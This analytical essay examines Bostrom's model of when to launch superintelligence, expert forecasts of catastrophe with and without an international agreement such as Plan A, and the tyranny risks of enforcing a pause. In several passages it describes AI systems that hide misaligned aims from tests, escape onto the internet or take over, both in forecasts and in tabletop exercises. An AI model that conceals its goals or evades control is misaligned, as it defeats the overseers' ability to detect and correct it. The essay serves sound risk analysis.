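In the simplest version, the only choice is to launch now or never. Average remaining life is 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

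(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1%

If a successful launch adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the limit falls to 33.3%. It rises to 66.7% if life after the launch is also twice as good. The 97% therefore depends mostly on the 1,400 years, and nobody has evidence that AI could give everyone the death rate of a 20-year-old. Jones's limit of 29% is lower partly because he assumes that AI only halves the death rate.

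### The timing rule

Waiting becomes attractive if safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and P(t) the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone. Expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards. Differentiating shows that waiting increases E as long as

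−P′(t) > m₀ × (1 − P(t)) − m₁

The left side is the speed at which the risk falls. The right side is the loss from waiting, which is the share of people who die in the meantime multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. The small term m₁ offsets part of this loss to account for the time people live while they wait.

Suppose that m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year. That is a continuous rate r of −ln(0.9), or 0.105, so the left side equals r × P. The two sides are equal when

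P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) = 0.0243 / 0.1304 = 18.6%

A risk of 50% takes ln(50/18.6)/0.105, or 9.4, years to fall to 18.6%. The formula in Bostrom's appendix and the table of waiting times in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the same answer. The table's wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year looks like a mistake, because the formula gives 31.4 years.

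At the start of the 9.4-year wait, delay is clearly worthwhile. A year's delay lowers the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but a launch would have had a 50% chance of killing them anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. By the end, the gain and the loss are both about two points a year. The full wait raises expected remaining life from 700 to 910 years.

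### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The table shows how the speed of safety progress changes the result. The waits are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which launching is best | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
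| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

If research does little to reduce the risk, people die during a delay and the danger stays almost the same. With a starting risk of 50%, launching immediately is best whenever the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. If research reduces the risk very quickly, it is best to wait for a much safer launch, but the wait is short. The longest optimal wait from the same starting risk is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7–8% a year.

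Long waits also require a high starting risk. A starting risk of 20%, Ord's figure for human-level AI, would justify a wait of only eight months if the risk fell by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if it fell by 50% a year. At a starting risk of 1%, only the fastest rate of decline in the table justifies waiting, for less than two months.

### How many people die during a pause

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so about 580 million would die during a 9.4-year pause. The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year implies far more deaths, with 21% of everyone now alive, or about 1.7 billion people, dying before the launch.

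The difference arises because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. People are much more likely to die late in life, and only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short pause. If the rate is changed to 0.76%, the formula gives the best time to launch as when the risk has fallen to 6%, which takes 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. On his other assumptions, the correct length would be between 9.4 and 20 years, because today's population would age during the pause and its death rate would rise.

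He also assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. When he discusses weaker AI systems, he notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and time to spread around the world. Superintelligence might shorten these delays, but he sets them to zero in the model.

### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. All the results below use an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The last row shows the result of his formula in an extreme case.

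| Version | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 25% | 6.7 years |
| As above, with diminishing value of extra years | 21% | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, life infinitely better after launch | 34% | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years of life at 3% a year reduces the value of success. A life expectancy of 1,400 years then counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years for about 18, so success makes life worth 1.8 times as much instead of 35 times. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also has a large effect on timing when safety progress is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

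The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but even an infinitely better life would justify waiting 3.6 years, because a failed launch would forfeit it. When the launch would make life better as well as longer, discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. If life would become twice as good, the best level of risk at which to launch is 19% without discounting and 25% with it.

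Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. To represent this, Bostrom draws on health economics and assumes that doubling a person's remaining years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. This assumption lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

Bostrom makes a qualitative case for giving priority to the worst off. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favors an earlier launch. He rejects the view that 70 years make a full life and later years add little, which would favor a later launch because a failed one would mainly harm the young. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life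 in exchange for excellent health.

### A short pause just before deployment

These results assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70% a year for perhaps a few weeks or months. The rate drops to 25% for about a year, then to 5% or 10% for several years, and finally to 2%.

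Under the timing rule, the best pause is then usually short because the risk must be higher to justify waiting as progress slows. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, waiting is worthwhile during the initial burst of progress whenever the risk is above 3%. That threshold rises to 12% once progress slows to 25% a year, 37% at 5% a year, and 53% at 2% a year. For a wide range of starting risks, Bostrom's full calculation gives pauses of months or a few years.

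In many scenarios he would also speed up development before that point, so that the burst comes sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, a system that would have been ready in five years is launched after 1.3 years.

Gan's takeoff model leads to nearly the opposite advice, because its most advanced systems are dangerous to keep in use even during a pause. In Bostrom's main scenarios, a finished system adds no danger until someone launches it. He also tests a version in which the death rate doubles once such systems exist, and the best pauses become only modestly shorter. The case for a late pause thus depends on whether developers can study a finished system without losing control of it or letting others misuse it.

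A late pause also gives developers time for tests. In another version of the calculation, they do not know the starting risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers their estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is to choose when to launch based on the results. A treaty with a fixed end date would lose this advantage unless its members could shorten or extend the pause.

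### How a badly run pause does harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would raise the risk of catastrophe. Governments might pause too early, conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A failed campaign could discredit the people who gave the warning or intensify competition between states, though he concedes that it might instead attract money for safety research.

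Other items on the list are governance failures, such as a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian or a temporary moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. He gives no probabilities for any of them, but his basic model shows how much a permanent ban would matter if it left everyone with their 40 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best pause adds 210 years to life expectancy, so it beats an immediate launch unless its chance of becoming permanent exceeds 24%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause adds only 0.8 years to an expectation of 1,120, and a one-in-1,300 chance of a permanent ban would cancel that gain.

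The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, though he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry more risk of bureaucracy and of an exemption for the military.

A verified international ban on new frontier systems might avoid the military exemption, but it would be the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Its enforcement body might also grow into a global totalitarian system. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes run by members. Bostrom worries in particular about bodies with wide discretion over timing. If the people in charge are neither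 very old nor ill, they will have a personal reason to wait, and so will their successors.

He is more favourable to a limited deal. If the United States and China were equally close to building dangerous systems, neither could pause alone without risking falling behind. They might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle. In Gan's main example, a pause between a leader and a follower can hold for up to 18.9 months, which is long enough for many of the late pauses that Bostrom calculates.

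### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Critics have used this to attack the whole method. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so this launch passes the test too. Most people would find it monstrous, yet it is better in one respect than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The critics conclude that anyone who rejects the certain killing should also reject the gamble.

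The objection also applies to the later models. In the worked case, launching at a risk of 18.6% has the same value as killing about 1.5 billion people for certain.

Bostrom has replied that 97% is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he does not call such a risk acceptable. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. A lottery also leaves some people dead and others alive, which many consider unfair even if everyone had the same chance. These replies weaken the comparison between the two cases, but in making them he also concedes that life expectancy alone cannot determine how much risk a society should accept.

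### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. For example, the model leaves out his concern for future generations. It also leaves out consent, although he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would find it absurd to risk extinction for a life of 1,000 years, though he cites no survey.

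Häggström also complains that Bostrom can promote a rapid launch and then, if challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis implies no particular policy. He has replied to similar complaints that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but considers it one part of a plausible ethics and worth studying separately. This is a fair defence of the formulas but a weaker defence of the slogan, which advises moving quickly.

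*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the model ignores outcomes worse than extinction. The timing rule can include them. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the best time to launch in the worked case would be when the risk had fallen to 9% instead of 19%, after 16 years instead of 9.4.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

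Other critics say the model leaves out the possibility that ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, could slow ageing, which would let people wait longer. Bostrom agrees that this might matter a great deal. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. But he treats such a breakthrough as a separate scenario and never estimates its probability, although he models the speed of safety progress in detail.

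Even a modest improvement in longevity would change the answer. If remaining life expectancy without superintelligence doubled to 80 years, the best choice in the worked case would be to wait 15 years and launch at a 10% risk. Bostrom has replied to critics that longevity research has progressed slowly so far. He adds that nearly superintelligent AI might speed up this research, which he sees as another argument for a late pause.

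### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a delay of a century would lose one ten-millionth of that future, so almost any reduction in risk would outweigh it.

People who only partly accept the impersonal view can still prefer a longer pause. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4 in the worked case, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

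The argument for very long delays assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) includes that danger. Superintelligence could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so postponing it prolongs exposure to them. If h is the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes, the chance of surviving until the launch and through it is e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t)). This chance is highest when

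−P′(t) / (1 − P(t)) = h

Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than h. This is the 2026 timing rule with h, the extinction hazard, in place of the death rate and m₁ set to zero. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches 0.9% if h is 0.1% a year, or 4.5% if h is 0.5% a year.

Binder calls any such estimate very speculative, but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. This is because, in the 2026 formula, the best risk at launch depends on how fast safety improves but not on the starting risk. If shared research suddenly cut the risk from 50% to 25%, people who cared only about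 their own lives would launch after 2.8 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would still be 19%. A treaty to share safety research might therefore also have to restrict when its members may deploy.

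## Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe with and without an agreement

Bostrom's and Gan's results depend on a starting risk and a rate of safety progress that both had to assume. A few forecasters have directly estimated the risk of catastrophe without an agreement (p₀) and with one (p₁). The main example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

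### The deal in Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would ban the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems automate AI research. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centers, including training methods, but data centers that serve customers would stay private. This would let companies in several countries catch up, so no project would gain an overwhelming lead. New American data centers might go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Development would stop for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up verification, and again in the 2030s when AI matches top human experts. The second pause could last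 until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* is an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. It reports that the plan's authors see a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his own estimate at least once. The 5–20% figure matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign for the deal, but it is not part of p₀ or p₁.

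Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A. Without it, he considers AI systems turning on humanity "more likely than not under current conditions" (quoted by Rodriguez and Cox). If that outcome counts as a catastrophe, p₀ is above 50% and the plan cuts the risk by more than 35 percentage points. A 35-point cut is almost nine times the break-even value in the example ledger.

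Kokotajlo thinks the default risk is high because a misaligned system could hide its aims until nobody can stop it, so developers cannot rely on tests to detect the problem. They may also have to stop and redesign their systems several times on the way to superintelligence, and safer designs may need more time or computing power. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He hopes that under Plan A they would first build trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, and that vast numbers of these AIs might finish the work in a few years.

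Kokotajlo attributes most of the remaining risk to two kinds of failure. The more likely one is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, probably early in the deal, when they have little experience. The other is that the deal collapses, for example because of a war over Taiwan.

The authors expect verification to be cheap because nearly all the relevant computing power is in large data centers. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion center. Governments could start sooner by sending inspectors to check that the chips are switched off, but they would lose the chips' output for the 6 to 18 months that a crash program to build monitored data centers might take. These estimates leave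 out other parts of the ledger's enforcement cost, C, such as the secrets that companies would have to publish and the danger of keeping data centers within a rival's reach.

### From 75% to 40% with a domestic cap

The AI Futures Project also estimated that a domestic policy, in which the government caps each company's risk as judged by outside assessors, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. This estimate comes from the worked example that Gan used to calibrate his takeoff model.

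Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting a loss of control also support a figure as high as 75%, because the example's 18-month takeoff leaves little time to find hidden failures or redesign systems. A cap could provide more time by forcing a company to slow down or do more safety work whenever assessors judged its plans too dangerous. But considerable risk would remain, because assessors can miss hidden failures too.

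A treaty's benefit depends on whether the United States would adopt the cap without one. If the United States would otherwise do nothing, a treaty would lower the estimate from 75% to Kokotajlo's 15%, a drop of 60 percentage points. If it would adopt the cap anyway, a treaty would lower the estimate by only 25 points. The second comparison may be more relevant, because Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He believes China would take the offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted burdensome limits. These differences are only a rough guide, since the estimates come from different scenarios.

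### Greenblatt's estimates for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who worked on *AI 2040*, ranked possible futures by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. His Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. In Plan D, which is close to today's world, perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plans B and C fall in between.

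*The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of an advocacy think tank, reports that Greenblatt first estimated a takeover risk of about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. On those figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points, or 84%. With his more recent estimate of about 19% for Plan A, the cut would be 26 points, or 58%. According to the essay, the larger cut would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

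Greenblatt's 19% estimate for takeover alone is higher than Kokotajlo's 15% for total catastrophe, although both worked on the same plan. The four-point gap is as large as the break-even value in the example ledger.

### Slow and rapid progress

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which is outside the project, surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

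| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

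The 10% is far below the AI Futures Project's estimates, but the definitions differ. The panel's definition would exclude an AI takeover that killed few people but include an AI-enabled pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, even if people kept control of AI. The rapid scenario also isn't a world without regulation. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

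### Why a conditional forecast is not a treaty's effect

The panel forecast the probability of catastrophe conditional on progress turning out to be slow or rapid, whatever the reason. Estimating the causal effect of a treaty would require comparing the same world with and without one.

The eight-point difference between 10% and 2% does not measure what a treaty would achieve, even if the treaty produced the same pace of progress. Progress might be slow because AI research runs into technical obstacles, in which case nobody would know how to build the most dangerous systems, with or without a treaty. Companies slowed by a treaty would still have chips and ideas they could use if it collapsed.

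A similar problem arises when forecasters compare worlds that sign an agreement with worlds that do not. Imagine 100 possible worlds, 40 with cautious governments and 60 with reckless ones. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 20% in the cautious worlds and 60% in the reckless ones. A treaty would cut the risk by ten points in any world, but only 20 of the cautious worlds sign one. The risk in those worlds is 10%. In the other 80 worlds, it averages

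(20 × 20% + 60 × 60%) / 80 = 50%

A forecaster who knew all this would correctly report a 10% risk with a treaty and 50% without one. But the treaty accounts for only 10 of the 40 percentage points. The other 30 come from cautious governments being more likely to sign.

Greenblatt's figures are open to this objection because his plans differ in political will as well as policy. A world willing to enforce Plan A would probably also make companies take more precautions even without a treaty. *The current bottleneck is political will* attributes the fall in risk partly to political will itself and partly to the extra time it allows for safety work, so a treaty may account for only some of the 26 points.

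Conditional forecasts can also understate an agreement's benefit if governments sign only once the danger is obvious. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Three or four ended with governments agreeing to an international shutdown because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. The risk in such worlds would be high despite the agreement, which would raise the estimated risk conditional on an agreement.

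### Criticisms of the numbers and the authors' replies

Forethought argues that a failed deal could be worse than no deal, because a new race would begin with far more computing power. How much this matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. If that risk is already 99%, a faster race adds little to it. If it is 10% because limited computing power would have prevented a runaway takeoff, a failed deal could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

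Whether a deal lowers the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the risk without one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 5% if the deal holds and 90% if it breaks down. If the risk without a deal is 75%, the deal lowers it as long as the chance of breakdown is below about 82%. If the risk without a deal is 10%, the chance of breakdown must be below about 6%. People who agree about how fragile a treaty is can therefore still disagree about whether to sign it.

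Kokotajlo replies that a broken deal would be no worse than never having had one, and perhaps somewhat better. He argues that destroying the new chips would return both sides to roughly where they started, and that safety science would have advanced in the meantime. Forethought doubts that governments would destroy the chips. If they didn't, safety science would still have advanced, but the extra knowledge would have to outweigh the danger of a much faster race. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on LessWrong, also treats breakdown as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

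Forethought also worries that the deal would help China catch up. Kokotajlo points out that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, and is sympathetic to the plan overall.

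Other critics question individual steps. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, finds the scenario's authors overconfident about striking bargains with misaligned AIs in 2035. It asks why those AIs would keep their word, since the scenario has no reliable lie detectors for AI until 2037. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. His argument addresses the downside of delay but doesn't show that the baseline risk is high.

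The estimates may also be for a better deal than governments would sign. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, America "makes only good choices". Kokotajlo thinks full research transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. The 5–20% covers anything like Plan A, so it may include deals without full transparency, and 15% could be too low an estimate of the risk of catastrophe under those deals.

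### How much weight the authors' estimates can bear

Some of the authors' estimates weaken the case for their proposal. They expect governments will probably not adopt it, Kokotajlo still sees about a one-in-seven chance of disaster if governments do, and Greenblatt's revision made the plan look less effective. This is some evidence that the authors are not just promoting their plan. But people who believe the baseline risk is 10% are less likely to spend a year designing a plan like this, so its authors are not a representative sample of forecasters.

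*The current bottleneck is political will* credits Greenblatt with a good record in predicting AI progress. That record is a reason to listen to him about how soon dangerous systems could arrive. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict what a treaty would do, because there is no existing AI treaty to check such forecasts against. More generally, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risk as uncertain.

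The tabletop exercises provide limited support. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are misaligned, so the results cannot show how likely misalignment is. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power without requiring transparency, and safety research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Slowing AI development may therefore achieve little if researchers cannot use the extra time.

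The forecasters' estimates are too imprecise to show whether an agreement is worthwhile when its benefit is close to break-even. Greenblatt's revision alone moved p₁ by 12 points, three times the ledger's break-even value of four points. If p₀ is 45% or more, an error of that size would still leave a large benefit. But if p₀ is only 10%, the expert panel's median for rapid progress, Greenblatt's revised relative cut of 58% would be 5.8 points, just above break-even. If the treaty itself caused only half of that cut, the benefit would be 2.9 points, which is below break-even.

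## Weighing lasting tyranny against extinction

An agreement that lowers the risk of catastrophe could still leave the world worse off if the body enforcing it became a tyranny that nobody could remove. The example ledger included this risk, with an invented probability of 2% and an invented loss half as large as the loss from catastrophe. A few authors have tried to estimate how likely a lasting tyranny is, or to judge when the danger would be worth accepting.

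### Caplan's odds of a totalitarian world state

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. These figures imply at most about a one-in-five chance that the world unites under one government.

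The number of countries matters so much because of how earlier totalitarian regimes ended. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last. Caplan thinks they could have. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with foreigners, but then it stagnates, and stronger neighbours may eventually be able to overthrow it. A world state would face neither the comparison with freer countries nor the threat of invasion, because there would be no other countries.

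Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer, since terror already kept the public obedient. He worries more about technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. Longer lives, which weigh heavily against delay in Bostrom's timing calculation, could therefore also make a tyranny last longer.

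He also describes how a treaty might lead to world government. In his scenario, countries sign a broad environmental agreement, pressure those that refuse, and create an agency whose decisions affect so much of the economy that it grows into a political union. Exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify this. But he concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

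Caplan admits that his numbers involve guesswork. They also do not directly measure the danger of an AI agreement, which would leave its members as separate countries and might last only decades, but they can be roughly converted. If a single government existed for the whole millennium and the hazard were constant, a 25% risk would correspond to about 0.9% over 30 years. If that government appeared only halfway through, the 30-year risk would be 1.7%. Both are below the ledger's 2%, although the danger would continue if the enforcement body outlived the agreement.

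### Technologies that might justify global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom instead asks what could make strong global governance worth its dangers. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were determined to use one, the world would have about 8,000 people ready to destroy a city.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and some people and governments have destructive motives. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom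 does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One remedy is policing so thorough that nobody can prepare an attack unseen. Everyone might wear a device with cameras and microphones, while software looked for suspicious behaviour. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is a global institution that can stop states from using or racing to build the most dangerous technologies. He accepts that such an institution would be a single point of failure, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it. He concludes only that the case for these powers grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and offers no verdict on the overall balance.

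The two remedies carry different risks of tyranny. When the danger comes from competition between states, Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether watching citizens would help. AI fits that description as long as dangerous systems require huge data centers, because governments can inspect those instead of people's homes. If anyone could build such a system at home, AI would resemble the battery-powered bomb, and a ban might require watching everyone.

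### A draft treaty that judges racing to be worse

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Members of its governance team drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using today's AI, but the halt might last for decades, making it much stricter than Plan A.

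Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's downsides. The world would forgo useful AI, and some of the treaty's powers could serve authoritarian ends. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. Scher and colleagues judge racing to be worse, but do not quantify any of these downsides.

They start from the claim that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including the regulators who would have to approve it. They argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction, which is around what many experts estimate for AI, would justify a halt, because governments impose strict safety rules against dangers hundreds of times less likely. On tyranny, they argue that an aligned superintelligence could give whoever controls it unrivalled power, and that on the present path between one and ten people might control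 it. A halt would give governments time to prevent this.

The comparison with other safety rules shows that a 10% risk is very high, but not that the treaty would reduce the risk enough to outweigh its costs. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. The case for extending the pause for decades must therefore be based on the risk that remains after five years, which might be much less than 10%, while the danger of authoritarian abuse continues.

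The draft contains safeguards against a takeover by one government. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China could each veto the governing council's decisions. Members would review the treaty every three years and could withdraw with 12 months' notice. By Caplan's reasoning, the continued independence and rivalry of the two countries would also help.

But the same rules could make the ban hard to lift. Fundamental changes need unanimous approval, so either country could block them. Withdrawing from the treaty would not free a country to build superintelligence either. During the notice period, the coalition could take steps to remove the withdrawing country's capacity to build it. The treaty would also permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks against any state that tried. The draft therefore protects better against one government seizing control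 than against the ban continuing after it is no longer needed.

### Could a pause become permanent or require a police state?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimates a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. The estimate covers national laws as well as treaties, and includes bans that are eventually lifted. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants, though some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research did. A pause in AI might be especially easy to extend because developers might be unable for decades to prove that a system is safe, since it could hide its intentions.

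Barnett also argues that a long pause would become harder to enforce every year. He thinks about 10^24 computing operations, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues more firmly that the means of enforcing a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

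Scher and colleagues agree about the trend but draw a different conclusion. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to stay equally strict. After about four years, it would cover ordinary personal computers. They do not want governments to monitor those, so they would restrict research into better algorithms instead. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

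Barnett objects that stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Monitoring even tens of thousands of specialists is far from monitoring everyone. But Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can do much of the research itself, governments would also have to control how people use existing systems, which would be more intrusive. The danger to freedom therefore grows the longer governments wait to sign.

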